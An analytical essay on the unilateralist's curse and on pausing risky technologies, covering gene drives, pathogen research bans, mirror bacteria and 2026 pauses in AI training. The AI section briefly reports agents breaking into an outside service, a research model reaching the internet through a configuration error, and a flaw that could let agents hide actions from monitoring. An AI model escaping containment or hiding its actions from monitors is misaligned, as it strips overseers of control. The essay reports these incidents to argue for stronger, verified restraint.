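Uganda's health ministry could set a careful standard for releasing the gene drive, but modified mosquitoes may still cross the border from a country with a weaker standard. When a technology spreads by itself, the government most willing to release it also decides for its neighbours. The same is true of laboratories that might one day build a mirror-image bacterium, a microbe made of reversed molecules that immune systems might not recognise. It is partly true of companies that train dangerous AI models.

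### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten governments could each release a harmful gene drive, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one releases it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if no government is reckless and all ten care only about the common good.

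In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each actor estimates the value of a release, with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead rises to about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. If the true value were −3, ten actors would produce a release only about 1% of the time. So the curse is worst when the harm is small compared with the errors in estimating it. With a new technology, those errors may be enormous, so the curse could be severe even when the harm is large.

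Hardly any wild rabbits lived in Australia in the first half of the nineteenth century, although many people could have brought them there. In 1859 a rich grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting and reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

A veto creates the opposite problem. If a release would do good, but all ten governments must agree to it and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same problem in reverse, and cite the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. Giving each of Uganda's neighbours a veto over the drive would therefore replace a bias towards release with a bias against it.

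The table shows what happens between these extremes, still with ten governments and a 10% error rate.

| Governments that must agree | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a good release is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 | 7% | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 6 | 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 610 |
| 8 | 1 in 2.7 million | 7% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

Governments that fear irreversible harm more than delay might reasonably require eight votes instead of six. But the chance of a mistake is tiny only if the governments' errors are independent. If all ten rely on the same study, they will all be wrong whenever the study is, and the chance of a mistake is 10% whichever row they choose. A vote is much more useful if some of the governments have done their own research.

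### What would lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people become less willing to act or block action alone, until the group is no longer biased either way. They suggest several ways to achieve this.

People can first share their evidence and argue about it, if they know who the others are and can talk to them. The information must also be safe to share, which a recipe for a deadlier virus is not. Even then, they may still disagree.

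An actor can also correct her own estimate of a release's value. If she is about to release something that nine others have held back, she is probably the most optimistic of the ten, and her estimate is probably too high, just as an auction's winner has probably paid too much. In one example, good and bad releases are equally common and the errors are as large as the typical differences in true value. With two actors, each should go ahead only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. To calculate this, she has to know roughly how many others there are, how large their errors tend to be, and whether they are making the same correction. Bostrom and colleagues concede that real people will often be unable to do this.

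It is easier to follow the group's decision while still disagreeing with it. An actor can obey a law, accept a majority vote or, if she can't contact the others, imagine how they would vote and act on that. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards release, because only one estimate would count, though it might be a bad one. The biologists who halted recombinant DNA work before Asilomar deferred to a group decision. National laws help less with a gene drive, because each country can still act alone.

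Someone also has to decide who can vote. Limiting the vote to those able to release the technology excludes anyone who thought it too dangerous to develop, and the people who would live with the results. In the mosquito case, a vote among laboratories with a working gene drive would exclude nearly every parent in Uganda, including those who want the drive as soon as possible.

Had Daniel Ellsberg followed the principle of conformity, he would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, in 1971, because most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues admit it isn't clear that the principle would have done more good than harm in the past, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, centres its reply on that admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the mavericks who were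 right and forget the others, and that past societies already had too much conformity for other reasons. Neither answer proves much. A better one is that most celebrated mavericks published books, leaked papers or tried out inventions, and society could survive their being wrong, so their record is weak evidence about releasing something that copies itself.

### Two halts to pathogen research

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had alarmed other scientists by adapting bird flu so that it spread between ferrets. The pause was to last until the government had a policy for reviewing such work. It ended in December 2017, when the health department published one for deciding which experiments to fund, although no one had shown during the pause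 that they were safe.

President Trump ordered a second halt in May 2025 with Executive Order 14292. The National Institutes of Health carried it out through notices that May and June, listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that officials suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. In that account, critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

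The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than 14 months. The United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026. The policy bans federal funding for work with a substantial risk of any of seven results, such as helping a germ spread or reviving an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. Projects that only might have such a result go to a new independent review body, which should normally answer within 90 days.

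The 2025 suspension continues until that body exists and the funding agencies have issued guidance. The policy gives the agencies 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. New findings about tuberculosis will not end the suspension sooner. The ban itself has no end date, though the White House science office must review the policy at least every four years.

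Scientists disagree about whether the new rules are good. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of such research, told reporters that the rules could prove too loose or too strict. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks they are meant to frighten researchers away from infectious disease. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that other specialists worry about preparedness for the next outbreak. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban. He also likes the separate review of doubtful cases, because no list could foresee everything biologists will try.

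That flexibility can also make decisions inconsistent. A project has the "potential" for a banned result if experts would expect the result with a "non-trivial likelihood", and one honest reviewer might take that to mean 1% and another 20%. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that the agencies adopt defined criteria, which would at least let a scientist with a suspended project know what she has to show.

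The ban also doesn't cover privately funded work, which would take a new law to stop. Suppose ten laboratories could carry out a dangerous experiment, each with a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, and the ban stops the seven that depend on federal grants. The chance that at least one of them does it falls from 65% to 27%. That is a large improvement, but the three laboratories still free to decide are the ones with the least supervision.

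### Mirror-image bacteria

The restraint on mirror-image bacteria began among the people who might have built them. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had hoped to help create mirror life, and that the group behind the warning included recipients of a $3 million grant from 2019 to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Adamala, Kay and 36 others published the warning in *Science* in December 2024. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) says that most of the group initially doubted the danger. They now fear lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

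They reject the compromise of building a bacterium that needs an artificial nutrient to live. Once it existed, other people could remove the safeguard fairly easily or repeat the method without it, so even a careful laboratory would make the job easier for less careful ones. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, John Glass, another of the group, imagines a drug company promising to build completely safe mirror life and asking everyone to trust its containment.

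Adamala and colleagues would lift the restraint only if there were "compelling evidence" that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers. Until then, they want funders to refuse any project that aims to make a mirror bacterium, and they want limits on a few steps towards one, such as making a complete mirror genome. They would not restrict the mirror-image molecules that chemists are developing as long-lasting drugs. They also suggest studying how immune systems react to such molecules, which requires no living mirror cell. Allowing this research largely avoids the problem Harris and Holm described, in which a ban prevents the experiments that could show it to be unnecessary.

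It is less clear whether anyone could ever meet the condition. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argues that a mirror bacterium would compete badly and is unlikely to survive well, because much of its potential food would have the wrong handedness. Adamala and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and that engineers could give a mirror strain the ability to eat ordinary sugar. So even proof that one strain would starve in soil, in water and inside animals would not apply to a strain modified in this way.

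A condition that nobody can meet amounts to a permanent ban. For mirror bacteria this doesn't seem to be a serious objection, because chemists can make mirror molecules without them and little would be lost. It is more serious for the tuberculosis projects, because patients may be waiting for the results.

Ellington also thinks the alarm comes too early. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that mirror life may be 10 to 30 years away. But restraint is easiest now, when no company depends on the technology and few laboratories could attempt it. At the error rate used earlier, the chance of at least one mistaken yes is 10% with one capable laboratory and 65% with ten.

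Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes Glass as saying that nearly everyone thinks creating mirror life is a bad idea, but adds that preventing it is proving difficult. Better methods of making mirror proteins would help drug developers but also bring a mirror cell closer. Nautilus describes a meeting in Manchester about the safety and ethics of such work. Some supporters of restraint argued in Think Global Health that scientists' voluntary restraint is not enough and must become policy. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for global rules and for companies to screen orders of synthetic DNA and RNA.

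A footnote in the American ban of July 2026 extends it to mirror organisms. According to Huxiu, no government had yet passed a law against creating them, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban the work at this stage.

### Pauses in AI training

AI companies restrained themselves several times in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August the company announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

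In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The company fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

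Eleven days may have been long enough to repair a containment fault. The pause was weaker in how it ended, because OpenAI set the condition for restarting, did the repairs and decided they were good enough. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the event. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Letting them try the same attacks again before the restart would have added some delay and given outsiders a reason to believe the fixes worked.

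In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for broader measures: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first measure, the only one of the three that a company can carry out alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He has a point, since a company can delay a model to address a specific fault it has found. But if each company decides alone, the most optimistic one still determines how fast the industry moves, even if all of them delay some products.

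President Trump rejected any brake on AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Under the voluntary accord he signed with six technology companies on 29 September, an outside auditor could check whether a company had kept to its own terms for a pause, but only if the company had put such terms in writing.

### Whether rivals would go on anyway

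Even if rivals would continue during a pause, as people often object, that may not justify joining them. Suppose our laboratory and a rival could each build a mirror bacterium, and each project has an independent 10% chance of letting it escape. If the rival is certain to build one, the chance of an escape is 10% if we abstain and 19% if we build one too. If our restraint would halve the chance that the rival goes ahead, abstaining lowers the chance of an escape to 5%.

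The argument that a rival will act anyway justifies abandoning restraint when the rival's action already does all the harm that ours would do. If Kenya had released a self-sustaining gene drive and it was spreading through Uganda, a Ugandan ban on releasing the same drive would prevent no harm. The argument can also justify going ahead when doing so gives protection, as when the people who repair software need a model as good as the attackers'. But that need doesn't justify training a far more capable model that no rival has.

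In many other cases the argument shows only that restraint has to be joint. Suppose a company values the outcome at 10 if it and its rival both pause, 7 if it races while the rival pauses, 4 if both race, and 0 if it pauses alone. The company does better by pausing if it is more than 57% sure the rival will pause too. Inspections that raised its confidence from 40% to 70% would be enough to give it reason to pause, without any punishment for racing.

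Suppose instead that racing while the rival pauses is worth 12, because the winner takes the whole market. The company does better by racing, whatever the rival does, and inspections can't change that. A penalty of 3 for racing would make pausing worthwhile if the company thought the rival was at least slightly more likely to pause than to race. A penalty above 4 would make pausing worthwhile whatever the rival did. A voluntary accord can therefore succeed with the earlier numbers but not with these.

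Mirror life looks more like the first set, since winning that race brings little, though a government might not believe the warnings or might think it could control a mirror bacterium as a weapon. A RAND strategy summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* advises the United States to start with China and build restraint through shared risk assessments. It warns that a ban agreed only among allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. The American policy of July 2026 makes cooperation with China harder, because it forbids federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", which Huxiu takes to include China. A Chinese laboratory testing how immune cells react to mirror proteins would need other funding, even though it might produce the evidence both countries need.

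With AI the potential gain is much larger, so the second set of numbers may be closer. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that a company can stop some work for a few weeks while competitors continue. They are poor evidence about a two-year pause, in which a company would lose far more of its lead.

### Emergency powers and established companies

Restraining a technology gives somebody power, and fear makes the public willing to grant it. The public may pay less attention to taking that power back, because the end of a danger is rarely news. Under an American law of 1976, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have kept renewing it for more than 45 years. Each renewal may have been justified, but an expiry date evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone reconsiders the question.

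Emergency restrictions on technology can also end quickly. The US government lifted its controls on Claude Fable 5 after 18 days, probably helped by the fact that there was one identified fault, a company with a strong incentive to fix it, and many customers waiting. A tuberculosis researcher with a suspended grant has much less influence. However, the government allows a faster review, within 30 days, for research needed in a declared health emergency, so such an emergency would loosen the restriction.

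Rules made in fear can also protect the leading companies. A $10 million safety assessment costs 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, and half for one that takes in $20 million. If governments banned training any model more capable than today's best, today's leaders would stay in the lead while the ban lasted. An agreement among competitors to slow down can resemble a cartel.

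Amodei runs one of the leading companies and might gain from a slowdown, so his terms deserve a close reading. His interest doesn't make him wrong, and a company trying to catch up has an equally strong motive to oppose him. The terms of a slowdown can remove much of the problem. Governments can base the rules on what a model can do instead of who made it, and help small developers pay for tests. They can also have someone other than the official who declared the emergency decide when it is over.

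### Dates, conditions and votes

Those who impose a restraint can end it on a fixed date, when stated conditions are met, or by a new vote. The most important difference between these options is what happens if nobody acts.

| How the restraint ends | If nobody acts | Main weakness | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | It lapses | The danger may be just as great on that day | Harm that people can reverse |
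| Stated conditions | It continues | Perhaps nobody is working to meet them | Irreversible harm, if safe research can supply the evidence |
| Fresh vote | It continues, unless the rules say otherwise | Repeated votes can end in a mistaken yes | Disagreement about values |

An expiry date is usually the best choice for a restriction on a hosted AI model, because the government can restrict the model again if the problem returns. But if a ban on a self-sustaining gene drive lapsed because parliament was too busy to renew it, a release could cause permanent change in several countries.

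Conditions for ending restraint keep the decision tied to the danger if they concern the danger itself. An example is waiting until studies have shown what eats the mosquito, rather than until the agencies have issued guidance. Somebody also has to pay for the studies, and somebody other than the developer or its opponents has to judge whether they are good enough.

No study can settle how much risk to accept, so when people disagree about it, a vote is hard to avoid. But repeating the vote every year recreates the unilateralist's curse, because approval in any one year is enough for release, just as approval by any one government would be. If voters have a 5% chance each year of wrongly approving a harmful release, the chance that they approve it at least once in 20 yearly votes is 64%. They can reverse a mistaken refusal at the next vote, but not an irreversible release. Voters can reduce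 this bias toward release by requiring new evidence before anyone reopens the question, or by requiring a larger majority for release than for continued restraint.

Uganda and the countries a drive could reach might combine all three. They could agree not to release a drive until named ecological studies are complete, and to vote in 2030, with eight out of ten votes needed for release. If the studies were unfinished by then, the countries would wait another year, and their ministers would have to publish the reason and the number of malaria deaths they expected from the delay. A government outside the agreement could still release a drive, so the members would do well to invite it to join, and offer it a share in the studies, before it has one to release.
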